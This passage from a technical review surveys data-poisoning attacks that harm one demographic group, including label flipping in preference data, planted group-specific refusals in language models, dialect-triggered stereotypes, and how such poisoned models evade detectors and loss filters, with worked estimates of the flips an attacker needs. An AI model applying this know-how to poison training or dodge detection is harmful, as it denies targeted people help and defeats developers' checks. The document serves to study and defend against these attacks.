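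The attacker picks the group either by known attributes, such as race, gender and education (FeatureMatch), or by clustering, which needs no such attributes (ClusterMatch). For ClusterMatch, the attacker trains a network on the separate sample, describes each record by the activity in one of the network's layers and sorts the records into 100 clusters. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, target damage in the five worst-hit clusters averaged 18.7% when the attacker clustered raw pixels and 32.7% when the attacker clustered last-layer activity. Groups that a network already represents separately therefore seem easier to poison.

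The attacker takes records of group members from the separate sample, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training data. The dose α is the number of added records divided by the number of honest records in the group, so at α = 1 half of the group's records are poisoned. The table shows the average result at α = 1 for the five worst-hit clusters.

| Task | Target damage, small model | Collateral | Target damage, large model | Collateral |
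|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from face photographs | 13.2% | 0.3% | 38.5% | 2.9% |
| Objects in photographs (CIFAR-10) | 32.7% | 1.4% | 61.6% | 1.3% |
| Tone of film reviews | 2.9% | −0.3% | 12.9% | 0.5% |
| Income from census data | 34.3% | 1.4% | – | – |

For the large face model, the attack added an average of 38 photographs to a training set of 7,000. These results are for the worst-hit clusters, which Jagielski and colleagues identified by measuring the damage on test data. A cluster of that size probably has only a few dozen test photographs, so luck may account for some of the damage.

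FeatureMatch was usually weaker, but it targets the groups a real attacker would have in mind. At α = 2, accuracy on Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% in the census data. In the face data, accuracy on one age band in the category for Latino and Middle Eastern faces fell from 100% to 60%. The face model received only pixels, so it must have learned features related to race and age without anyone labelling them. Knowing the developer's model also helped the attacker. When the attacker clustered CIFAR-10 with a different network, target damage in the worst clusters dropped to about 16%.

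### What the impossibility theorem proves

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that a certain kind of learner has no defence. This learner knows which of k non-overlapping groups each record belongs to, and it gives every member of a group the label that is more common among only that group's training records. For any dataset of n records, an attacker can add at most n/k records and make the learner keep its original decisions less than half the time.

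If n records are divided among k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k records. An attacker can copy those records and flip the labels on the copies. Both labels are then equally common in that group, and no one can tell from the data which set came first. One more false record gives the attacker the majority. The attack takes fewer added records when the smallest group is rare. With 1,000 records in five groups, n/k is 200, but if the smallest group makes up 1% of the population, 20 added records are enough with a probability above 99%.

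Once a group has as many false records as honest ones, no algorithm can tell from those records alone which to trust. This argument assumes that a model decides about each group in isolation, which few real models do. Theory suggests that nearest-neighbour methods and some very flexible linear models come close, and neural networks may too. But in the experiments, no group's accuracy fell to zero, even at α = 2, with two false records for every honest one.

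The theorem also covers only defences that work without human help. A developer with carefully checked records about each group could notice that the model had gone wrong on one group, although, as Jagielski and colleagues point out, the developer would need to know which groups to check. The records in the theorem also carry no information about who supplied them, so the theorem doesn't rule out defences that use it. A company that collects preference labels usually knows which contractor or account supplied each one, and 100 false labels from one person are easier to spot than one each from 100 people.

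Tests of existing defences gave mixed results. One defence, TRIM, is a loss filter like those described earlier. In an artificial example, a group had 20 honest records and 30 false ones. The model fitted the false majority, so the honest records had the highest loss and TRIM dropped them, which made the damage worse. On the face data at α = 2, TRIM cut target damage from 48% to −2% in one group and from 31% to 6% in another, but in two more groups the damage went from 29% to 19% and from 24% to 26%. The researchers had given TRIM the exact number of false records to look for.

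### Easier and harder groups

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, asked why some groups can be harmed with so much less poison than others. They measured the difficulty of attacking a group as the smallest number of added records that made a classifier get at least half of the group wrong, divided by the size of the clean training set. They attacked linear support vector machines with a stronger method than label flipping, and tested about 12,300 groups in artificial data and 2,736 in the census data.

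When the two classes overlapped heavily, almost every group was easy to attack. In one such dataset, the hardest group to attack required poison equal to 3.5% of the training set. When the classes were well separated, the amount of poison needed varied much more between groups, from about 5% to 36% of the training set in one dataset.

Neither the size of a group nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted the difficulty. The best predictor was

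loss difference = L(best model that gets at least half of the group wrong) − L(clean model)

where L is the loss on the clean training data. A small difference means that a classifier can get this group wrong and still do well on everyone else, so the attacker has to outweigh little more than the group's own honest records. When the difference is large, any boundary that misclassifies the group also misclassifies its neighbours, and the neighbours' records pull the boundary back during training.

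Rose and colleagues had less success finding a description that a developer could use without training extra models. Among census groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, a group was easier to attack if many people with the same attributes had the opposite label in the clean data. But groups that were also alike in this respect still varied widely in how hard they were to attack. Two groups of women in clerical jobs, similar in size and both classified perfectly, differed only in their recorded relationship status. Attacking the group listed as "unmarried" took poison equal to 2% of the training set, compared with 7% for the group listed as "not in family". A list of demographic groups is therefore a poor guide to which is most exposed.

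### Model size

A linear classifier has one straight boundary, so poison in one place also moves predictions elsewhere. A larger network can bend its boundary around a single group. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested whether this flexibility makes larger models more vulnerable. They did 1,626 poisoning runs on census records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities, defining groups by attributes and flipping existing labels instead of adding records.

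When two thirds of a group's labels were flipped, the largest models had 89% more target damage than the smallest on the census data, 45% more on the comments and 22% more on the photographs. When half were flipped, the differences were 82%, 27% and zero.

Model size mattered most for groups of medium size. Flipping two thirds of the labels in one group of 314 harmless comments that mentioned Buddhists lowered a very small language model's accuracy on the group by 2 percentage points and a medium-sized model's by 82. In the largest groups, the damage was about equal for all the models. The smallest groups were hard to poison at any model size, with average target damage of 4% for the comments and 9% for the photographs.

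This is compatible with the finding by Rose and colleagues that group size doesn't predict difficulty, because the two teams measured different things. Rose's team measured the poison needed as a share of the whole training set. Gupta and colleagues flipped the same share of each group's records, 40 in a group of 60 and 4,000 in a group of 6,000. A model that learned each group separately would follow the flipped majority in a group of any size. The smallest groups resisted, so the models' behavior on them probably depended largely on what the models had learned from other records.

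Target damage also depended on the type of data. For groups that made up about 3% of the training data, it reached 80% in the census data but only about 35% for comments and 25% for photographs. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because census records state a person's group outright, while an image model must infer traits such as age from pixels. If they are right, an assistant would be more exposed when prompts name a group than when it has to infer the group from, say, dialect. But these models were all tiny compared with today's assistants, and the doses were very high, so the trend with model size may not continue.

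### Attacks on fairness measures

Some attackers would rather widen the gap between two groups than raise one group's errors. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, looked at the ratio

disparate impact = rate of favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group / rate in the advantaged group

US employment regulators use 0.8 as a rule-of-thumb minimum for the ratio of the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes to the advantaged group's. The attack alters the features of poisoned records with a gradient method like the one Biggio and colleagues used on support vector machines, but it aims to shift favourable outcomes from the disadvantaged group to the advantaged one. On COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 Florida offenders that researchers use to predict reoffending, the attack widened the disparity and reduced accuracy modestly. It also worked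 when the attacker optimised the poison on a substitute model, although the results became erratic once the poison exceeded about 20%. The effect was weaker on decision trees and random forests.

*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler method, the anchoring attack. The attacker picks a person in the disadvantaged group who has a favourable label and adds near-copies with the unfavourable label, then does the reverse in the advantaged group. This requires no gradients, so people who control only labels could imitate it by giving the disadvantaged group worse labels and the advantaged group better ones. The attack widened the gap between men and women on three datasets, but it used many false records, from 10% to 100% of the number of clean ones.

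Both teams also tried an attack that aimed only to reduce accuracy, and it harmed fairness much less. A developer who tests a training method only against that kind of attack could therefore miss its weakness to attacks that target fairness.

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, prove that for some learning problems, no training method can guarantee a fair classifier if an attacker controls a random fraction of the records, however much data the developer collects. The attacker may replace those records with anything, including false group membership. The unavoidable unfairness is inversely proportional to the rarer group's share of the population. The classifier can still have the best possible accuracy, so accuracy tests would not reveal the problem. This is a worst-case result, and it assumes that the attacker knows the learning method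 and all the data.

### Do fairness constraints help?

Developers sometimes train a classifier under a constraint that keeps its error rates similar across groups. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* that such constraints can make poisoning easier. In their most restricted attack, the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labeled records to add. The table shows the gap in error rates between Black and white people in COMPAS test data, with one added training record for every ten clean ones.

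| Largest gap allowed in training | No attack | Attack on accuracy only | Attack that also exploits the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.21 | 0.26 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Without an attack, the constraints made the models fairer. Under an attack that targeted only accuracy, the models with the two strictest constraints were about as unfair as the unconstrained model. Under the attack designed for constrained models, they were more unfair than the unconstrained model was under its own attack.

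The attacker put most of the added records in the smallest subgroup, people from the smaller racial group who had the rarer label. An unconstrained model got almost all of these records wrong but lost little overall accuracy. A constrained model had to equalise the error rates, so it gave these records extra weight and lost accuracy elsewhere, mostly on the majority group. Chang and colleagues had removed hard-to-classify records from the clean data and let the attacker use them, which probably enlarged the effect. They saw the same pattern on census data.

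### 2,000 pairs in a dataset of 100,000

The same arithmetic applies to preference data. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 preference pairs concern one group, and each contains a fair answer that helps the person and an unfair one that refuses. Honest labellers choose the fair answer 80% of the time, so the labels split 1,600 to 400 and the best-fitting reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39.

We assume that β is 0.5, as in the earlier example, and that the starting model writes the two answers equally often. Other groups have the same 80% majority and no poison, so the tuned assistant gives them the fair answer 94% of the time. The last column shows the demographic parity difference, the gap between two groups in the rate of a favourable outcome.

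| Labels flipped | Share of all pairs | Fair against unfair | Reward gap | Group gets the fair answer | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,600 to 400 | 1.39 | 94% | 0 points |
| 400 | 0.4% | 1,200 to 800 | 0.41 | 69% | 25 points |
| 700 | 0.7% | 900 to 1,100 | −0.20 | 40% | 54 points |

The attacker needs to flip only 600 labels, 30% of the group's total, to produce a tie, because honest labellers have already cast 400 votes for the unfair answer.

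The usual accuracy test would hardly detect any of this. After 400 flips, the reward model still ranks the fair answer higher, so its accuracy doesn't change. After 700 flips, it matches 20% of honest labels about this group, down from 80%. If it matches 73% of labels elsewhere, its overall accuracy falls from 73.1% to 71.9%.

Whether one bad contractor could flip 0.4% of the pairs depends on how the company hands out the work. If 40 contractors each label 2,500 random pairs, 0.4% of the total is 400 pairs. Each contractor gets about 50 pairs that concern this group and would honestly choose the fair answer in 40 of them, so 400 flips would take ten contractors. But if the pairs about this group are in a language that only four of the contractors read, each of the four labels 500 of them and would honestly choose the fair answer in 400, so one could make all 400 flips alone.

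### When groups share features

The example assumes that the reward model learns the group's pairs separately from all the others, as in the impossibility theorem. Suppose instead that another 18,000 pairs offer the same choice for other groups, with the same 80% majority, and that the reward model has a single fairness weight for all groups. The honest labels now split 16,000 to 4,000. Flipping 700 of the target group's labels changes this to 15,300 to 4,700, and the reward gap falls only from 1.39 to 1.18. Even if the attacker flips all 1,600 of the group's fair labels, the gap is still 0.94. The gap also shrinks by the same amount for every group, not just the target group.

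A real reward model probably falls between these extremes. It can learn a general preference for fair answers and also an exception for one group. The exception is easier to learn when the prompts clearly identify the group and when the model is large enough to fit the exception without changing its scores for other answers. Rose and colleagues measured a loss difference on linear classifiers. The counterpart for a reward model is how much worse it would fit the other honest pairs if it had to rank this group's answers wrongly.

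Sharing features protects the group less if the developer gives its pairs extra weight, a common way to compensate for scarce data. If each of the 2,000 pairs counts ten times, the 700 flips leave a weighted split of 23,400 to 14,600 across all 20,000 pairs. The shared reward gap then drops to 0.47, compared with 1.18 without the extra weight. As in the experiments by Chang and colleagues, a measure meant to help a small group gives the group's poisoned records more influence over everyone else.

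## Uneven effects across groups in assistants: the evidence

Researchers have trained language models to refuse ordinary questions connected with one group while answering the same questions for everyone else, but they used example answers rather than preference labels. No published study appears to have poisoned preference pairs about one demographic group and compared how the tuned assistant treated that group and others. The argument that poisoned pairs could cause uneven treatment therefore relies on related experiments and the arithmetic in the previous section.

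### Teaching a model to refuse one group

In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) tried to make a model refuse questions about men or the US Democratic Party, and questions asked from the point of view of a gamer or a lawyer. They used GPT-4o to write the poisoned examples, each a harmless request followed by an apology and a refusal.

For men and the Democratic Party, the researchers also took the same requests, swapped in another gender or party, and added helpful answers. These matched examples teach the model to refuse because of the group rather than the subject of the request. The clean examples in Clarke and colleagues' experiments provide the same kind of contrast.

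The training set had 10,000 examples: 8,500 ordinary instructions with answers, 300 refusals of harmful requests and 1,200 examples from the attacker. The researchers trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the unchanged original model. They made 100 passes through the data and tested the resulting model on 100 requests per target. The table shows refusals by Llama 2 7B and the demographic parity difference between the target and comparable groups.

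| Attacker's share of the data | Scope of the refusals | Target requests refused | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | Any subject, average of four targets | 90.5% | 88.5 points |
| 2% | Any subject, average of four targets | 68% | 66 points |
| 0.2% | One narrow subject | 73% | 71 points |

The result in the last row took about 20 examples. As an example of a narrow subject, Al Mamun and colleagues suggest making the model refuse questions about the Democratic Party only when they concern healthcare policy. An attacker who wants the model to refuse in every context has to cover many more kinds of question.

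At the 12% rate, the poisoned models refused only about 2% of harmless requests on unrelated topics. Their helpfulness and safety scores stayed close to those of clean models, so a developer who ran only the usual tests would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### A medical chatbot and a CV screener

Al Mamun and colleagues then built applications on poisoned models. For ChatDoctor, an open-source medical chatbot that asks patients for their ethnicity when they log in, they poisoned an adapter for Llama 7B and tuned it further on 10,000 doctor-patient exchanges. They asked it 100 medical questions from patients listed as South Asian. With 1% poison, it refused 23% of these questions but almost none of the same questions from patients of other ethnicities, a parity gap of 23 points. With 100 questions per group, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the gap is real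 but its size is uncertain.

In the second application, Llama 2 13B summarised a CV and then judged whether the candidate suited the job. The poison taught the model to refuse to summarise CVs from Stanford University graduates. With 1% poison, the system rejected 27% of 100 suitable Stanford candidates, but 2% of the same candidates when the researchers changed the university. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* reports a parity gap of 27 points, but the difference between these two rates is 25 points.

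The experiment is useful mainly for showing how the harm arose, since Stanford graduates are not a demographic group and are generally not disadvantaged. The model's refusal left the summary without the candidate's qualifications, and the next step gave that summary a low score. A recruiter who saw only the final decisions would have known that the candidate was rejected, but not that the model had refused.

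Across nine other chat applications, including career advice and education, the refusal rate for the target group reached 40% when 1% of the data was poisoned, and the gap between groups reached 38 percentage points.

### Further training and detectors

Further training weakened the bias but did not remove it. Al Mamun and colleagues trained the poisoned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 instructions about cricket. After 150 passes, it still refused 27% of questions about men, 26% about the Democratic Party, 20% from lawyers and 19% from gamers. Cricket has little to do with any of these groups, so the new data contained few examples that contradicted the poisoned ones. Training on helpful answers to questions about the affected group might work better, but a developer would first have to identify that group.

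The attack also evaded several detectors. PEFTGuard, a classifier that inspects an adapter's weights, labelled all ten poisoned adapters as benign, even though the researchers had added refusal attacks on other targets to its training data. It correctly flagged adapters with other kinds of attack. A second detector checks for unusual activity inside the model while it processes a prompt. Its accuracy was at least 98% on two ordinary backdoors, but only 5–13% on the refusal attack. Guessing would be about 50% accurate on an even mix of clean and poisoned prompts, so the low figures are probably the share of poisoned prompts it caught.

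Removing training examples with high loss was no better than chance at finding the poisoned ones. With 1% poison, the researchers discarded the half of the training data with the highest losses, which removed 48% of the poisoned examples. They suspect that refusals don't stand out because the model's safety training has already taught it to refuse.

The attack also worked in federated learning, where several parties train copies of a model and a server combines their updates. Two malicious parties out of ten made the combined model refuse 95% of questions about the Democratic Party. The refusal rate was still at least 91% when the server used each of four defences.

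None of these detectors compared the model's answers across groups. The researchers' own tests did, and a developer who ran them on the right group would almost certainly have noticed the 66-point gap. The attack is therefore hard to detect mainly for someone who doesn't know which groups to check.

### Stereotypes planted through a dialect

A prompt's dialect can reveal a group without naming it. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) paired prompts written in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) with answers that expressed racial stereotypes, mixed these examples into a public instruction dataset and trained adapters for two Llama 3.2 models. They then measured the toxicity of answers to prompts in AAVE and to the same prompts in standard American English.

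| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | 1B, AAVE | 1B, standard | 3B, AAVE | 3B, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| 200 | About 4,000 | 23.84 | 11.5 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

Toxicity was higher for AAVE in every row, so the attack could affect speakers of one dialect more than others. The size of the effect is much less certain. With nearly four times as much clean data mixed in with the 200 poisoned examples, toxicity for AAVE almost tripled in the small model and nearly vanished in the larger one. The last two rows are evidence against Abbas and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more vulnerable. Differences between training runs could explain much of this pattern.

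The clean 3B model already gave more toxic answers to AAVE prompts, 5.30 against 0.80. Four of its six poisoned versions had a smaller gap between the dialects than the clean model did, so a developer could not have told from a single test of one of these models whether anyone had poisoned it.

### How far the refusal result carries over

Al Mamun and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why refusals are easy to plant, and it applies to preference tuning too. They measure how far a model has to move from its starting point by the KL distance, the same quantity that developers penalise during reinforcement learning. If a model refuses a request with probability p and the attacker wants probability α, the smallest possible distance is

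cost of refusal = α · ln(α/p) + (1 − α) · ln[(1 − α)/(1 − p)]

Raising refusals from 2% to 68% requires a KL divergence of about 2.0 nats from the original model. Raising a particular new answer from one in a million attempts to 68% requires at least 8.8 nats. Refusal requires a smaller change because the model already refuses occasionally. The comparison would reverse for a model that almost never refused.

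The reward formula from the first section shows roughly what labellers would have to supply. Treat each reply as either an answer or a refusal. Moving from 2% to 68% refusals multiplies the odds of refusing by about 104, and tuning multiplies those odds by exp(Δ/β), so the reward gap in favour of refusing must be

Δ = β · ln 104 ≈ 4.6β

With β = 0.5, the gap is 2.3, and the reward model learns it when 91% of the labels about the group favour refusal. With β = 0.1, the gap is 0.46, and 61% of the labels are enough. In the earlier example, where 2,000 of 100,000 pairs concerned one group, the attacker would have to flip about 1,420 labels (1.4% of the dataset) in the first case and about 830 (0.8%) in the second. These rates are close to those in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* only because the imagined group is so small. The calculation also assumes that the reward model learns the group's pairs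 separately and that training fits the labels fully.

The effect is likely to be weaker in practice. The supervised attack showed the model each refusal 100 times, whereas Rando and Tramèr mostly ran reinforcement learning for a single pass. In the earlier DPO experiments, models also picked up planted content less readily than through imitation, and they could learn a planted preference but seldom acted on it.

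The attacker's position also affects which examples they can poison. Al Mamun and colleagues consider an attacker who writes every poisoned example, trains an adapter on them, and uploads it for others to download. A contractor choosing between answers can reward a refusal only when one of the answers is a refusal, and a set of ordinary questions may contain few such pairs. Someone who adds records to a public preference dataset could write a refusal for every prompt.

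The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an assistant can learn to selectively refuse one group, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many false preference labels that would take.

### Flipping preference labels by topic

The closest experiment on preference labels concerns a different attacker, who supplies or alters the software that developers use for preference tuning. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes a tool that finds the pairs on a chosen topic in its user's dataset and flips their labels before training. The user wants to reduce hate speech, and the flipped labels work against that goal.

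Entezami and Naseh trained a classifier to recognise hate speech about gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion or age. They assembled 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, including 1,548 (25%) that the classifier had marked. They then flipped between a quarter and all of the marked pairs. The table shows how often two small reward models agreed with human labels afterwards.

| Marked pairs flipped | Labels flipped | Poisoning rate | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
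|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 65.74% | 66.65% |
| 25% | 387 | 6.25% | 63.66% | 65.61% |
| 50% | 774 | 12.5% | 62.67% | 66.00% |
| 75% | 1,161 | 18.75% | 59.90% | 63.01% |
| 100% | 1,548 | 25% | 59.08% | 63.36% |

Accuracy fell by less than 7 points even when the tool reversed a quarter of the dataset. The human labels in the test covered many subjects, so averaging over them partly hid the damage to one topic.

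Entezami and Naseh then tuned three versions of GPT-2 with the poisoned reward models and scored the answers with a clean reward model. Scores generally fell, most clearly when the tool had flipped every marked pair. The shift followed no consistent pattern across model sizes, and the largest model had only 762 million parameters.

The study shows that flipping labels by topic can undermine training on that topic. It doesn't show that an attack can harm one group and spare others, because the researchers pooled all six categories and didn't report results for each group. By their measure, the attack would work equally well if it made the assistant hateful towards everyone. The software also had access to the whole dataset, although a contractor could apply the same selection rule to the pairs they received.

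Other preference experiments involved groups but did not measure unequal treatment. Baumgärtner and colleagues included refugees among their targets, but they counted mentions in the intended tone and did not test how the assistant treated refugees who asked for help. Hahm and colleagues amplified claims that one gender is superior, using labels that rewarded only answer quality. An assistant with that bias might insult women and still answer their questions as fully as men's, so biased statements and unequal help need separate tests.

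| Study | What the attacker changed | Separate results for the target group and others |
|---|---|---|
| Al Mamun and colleagues | Example answers | Yes |
| Abbas and colleagues | Example answers | Yes, for two dialects |
| Entezami and Naseh | Preference labels | No |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Injected preference pairs | No |
| Hahm and colleagues | Answers that honest labellers compared | No |

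### Measuring unequal treatment

The simplest test uses matched prompts, which are identical except for the group. A tester might ask how to appeal against a benefits decision as a Polish tenant and then as a Nigerian tenant. For requests that deserve an answer,

demographic parity difference = share of group A's requests answered − share of group B's requests answered

If the assistant answers 98% of requests from one group and 93% from the other, the difference is 5 points. The requests have to be ones both groups could sensibly make, because swapping "men" for "women" in a question about prostate cancer also changes whether the question makes sense.

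A tester must also decide what counts as an answer. To identify refusals, Al Mamun and colleagues searched for stock apologies, then had GPT-4 check that the reply contained no useful information. This method would miss an attack that made the assistant give one group shorter or less accurate answers without changing the refusal rate, so a fuller test would also grade the quality of the answers.

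People who write to an assistant seldom announce their ethnicity or religion, and different groups ask different questions. Matched prompts ignore both facts. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, propose comparing average reward scores on each group's own questions, provided that the answers are equally good. They call a reward model fair if

|average reward for group A − average reward for group B| ≤ ε

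for a small tolerance ε. Their groups were eight academic fields, with 2,000 paper titles as prompts and the published abstracts as answers in each. All eight reward models that they tested gave significantly different averages to different fields, and in every model at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed.

Such gaps are hard to interpret, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to every answer about economics would not change the loss. It would not change the best policy either, since the extra points also cancel in the formula for π. A reward model trained this way can therefore give economists lower average scores without treating their answers any worse. Song and colleagues also divide the largest gap by the overall average score, which depends on an equally arbitrary zero point. Their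 results for different models range from 9.78% to 262.89%, and one is negative.

A more informative measure compares how strongly the reward model prefers helping to refusing:

margin = r(x, helpful answer) − r(x, refusal)

margin gap = margin for group A − margin for group B

Any constant the reward model adds to all answers for a prompt now cancels. A tester can use the implied reward m of a DPO-tuned model in the same way. The margin can also reveal a shift before the assistant starts refusing people. If poison reduces one group's margin from 3 to 1, the reward model still prefers the helpful answer in both cases, but the gap is 2.

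Another way to avoid the problem is to keep the prompt fixed and change only the answer. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) adds short statements such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the start of otherwise identical answers. This isolates the effect of those words, but real answers rarely begin like that, so the test doesn't show how often the effect would matter in use.

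### How many prompts a test needs

A small gap can easily arise by chance. Suppose a clean assistant refuses 2% of ordinary requests and poison raises the rate to 7% for one group. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. With refusal rates p₁ and p₂, the standard approximation is

prompts per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

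where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. For this example,

7.84 · (0.0196 + 0.0651) / 0.05² ≈ 266

so the test needs about 270 prompts per group. With 100 per group, the number that Al Mamun and colleagues used, it would detect the gap only about 40% of the time.

| Refusal rates | Prompts needed per group |
|---|---|
| 2% and 25% | About 30 |
| 2% and 7% | About 270 |
| 2% and 4% | About 1,140 |

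Matching questions across the two groups can reduce these numbers. If the assistant refuses the same 2% of questions for both groups and a further 5% only for the target group, about 160 matched questions are enough. The questions must differ from one another, because asking one question 270 times shows only how the assistant treats that question.

Testing many groups increases the risk of a false alarm. With 41 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 88%. A tester can correct for this by dividing the 5% among the comparisons, but detecting the rise from 2% to 7% then takes about 560 prompts per group, or about 23,000 in total. An automated test can run that many, but the tester still has to choose the right groups and subjects. An attack confined to one narrow subject, like the 20-example attack in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, might affect only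 a handful of the questions in a broad test.

### Gaps without an attacker

Assistants treat groups differently even when nobody has poisoned their training data. Khorramrouz and Levy (*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, 2025) wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as asking for an essay that insults a group, and filled in each template with 41 groups. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Refusal rates differed significantly by gender, sexual orientation, nationality and religion in every model, except for gender in GPT-4o. The models tended to refuse most often when the request attacked Jews, Muslims, Mexicans or transgender people, and less often when it attacked men, Americans or Taoists.

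Here a refusal protects the group, whereas in the poisoning experiments refusals denied people help. The figures therefore can't serve as the normal refusal rate for ordinary questions, but they show that safety training can make refusals depend on the name of a group. If the same caution spread to harmless questions about Muslims or transgender people, the result would look much like the attack by Al Mamun and colleagues.

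Reward models can also score dialects differently. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared the scores for paired texts in standard English and AAVE. The average gap differed significantly from zero for eight of the ten reward models. But every model favoured standard English on some tasks and AAVE on others, so opposite biases could cancel out in the average. The direction of the average gap also depended on the underlying language model. The gap was 0.41 for a reward model built on a base version of Llama 8B and −0.19 for one built on an instruction-tuned version.

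Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models poorly matched the opinions of several demographic groups and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models to take a group's view did not fully correct this. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), which examines bias against African American Language, notes that little is known about who labelled most reward datasets. Without that information, an outsider can't easily tell whether a bias came from unrepresentative labellers or dishonest ones.

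Honest human preferences are one likely source of uneven effects across groups. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnicity biases from human preference datasets into reward models for images, the same route that poisoned labels would take. Language models that replace human labellers can add bias too. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models scored tweets in AAVE low on positive traits more often than tweets in standard English.

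Combining different people's preferences might also serve some groups worse than others. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters, with 20 each preferring concise, detailed or technical answers. One reward model trained on all of them agreed with the best-served group 56.2% of the time and with the worst-served group 40.3%. Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the gap to the dominance of the majority, but the groups were equal in size. The model's overall accuracy was also only 46.9%, worse than guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence for their explanation.

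Even compressing a finished model can change how it treats groups. Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that quantization changed some answers from unbiased to biased and others the opposite way, and that the balance between the two differed across social groups. The changes were most common where the model had been uncertain.

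The word "fairness" could mislead developers who want to prevent such gaps by adding a fairness constraint to reward training. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines fairness as spreading rewards evenly over different kinds of data, and distinguishes this from social bias.

### Telling poison from an ordinary gap

Because clean models have gaps too, a developer should compare the tuned assistant with the same model before preference tuning:

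excess gap = gap after tuning − gap before tuning

The starting and tuned models should be tested on the same prompts, with their weights stored in the same format so that quantization doesn't distort the comparison. Subtracting one model's gap between groups from the other's combines the sampling errors of both gaps. If the starting model refuses 2% of requests from each group and the tuned model refuses 2% from one and 7% from the other, a test with separate prompts for each measurement needs about 390 prompts per group, compared with 270 to test the tuned model's gap alone.

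An excess gap shows that something in the tuning affected the groups differently, but honest, biased labels could have the same effect as false ones. An experimenter can separate these causes by adding the poison deliberately. One set of models would train on clean preference pairs, a second on pairs with flipped labels about one group, and a third on pairs with the same number of flips spread over all groups. If only the second set treated that group worse, the targeting would be responsible. Each set would need several training runs, since results as erratic as those of Abbas and colleagues could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the poison.

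## Finding poisoned comparisons and poisoned models

A developer can look for poison in the preference pairs before training or in the assistant afterwards. To screen the pairs, the developer gives each one a suspicion score and removes or rechecks those that score highest. Researchers often rate these scores by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned pair scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

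Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, compared several detectors on preference data. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of the labels to imitate labellers who favour long answers. In another 15,000 pairs, they flipped 4.17% to imitate labellers who favour flattery. They trained a Llama 3 8B reward model on each set and scored every pair. The last two columns show how many unflipped pairs each detector wrongly flags when it catches 80% of the flipped ones.

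| Suspicion score | AUC, length | AUC, flattery | Honest pairs flagged, length | Honest pairs flagged, flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 | 34% | 51% |
| Low confidence in the recorded label | 0.616 | 0.585 | 64% | 70% |
| Entropy of the model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 | 67% | 72% |
| Distance from the average trusted pair | 0.576 | 0.560 | 72% | 76% |
| Distance from the nearest trusted pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 | 70% | 77% |

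### High loss

A pair's loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the reward model assigns to the recorded choice. The confidence score in the table uses p itself and ranks the pairs in the same order as the loss, so a loss filter would have the same AUC, 0.616 at best.

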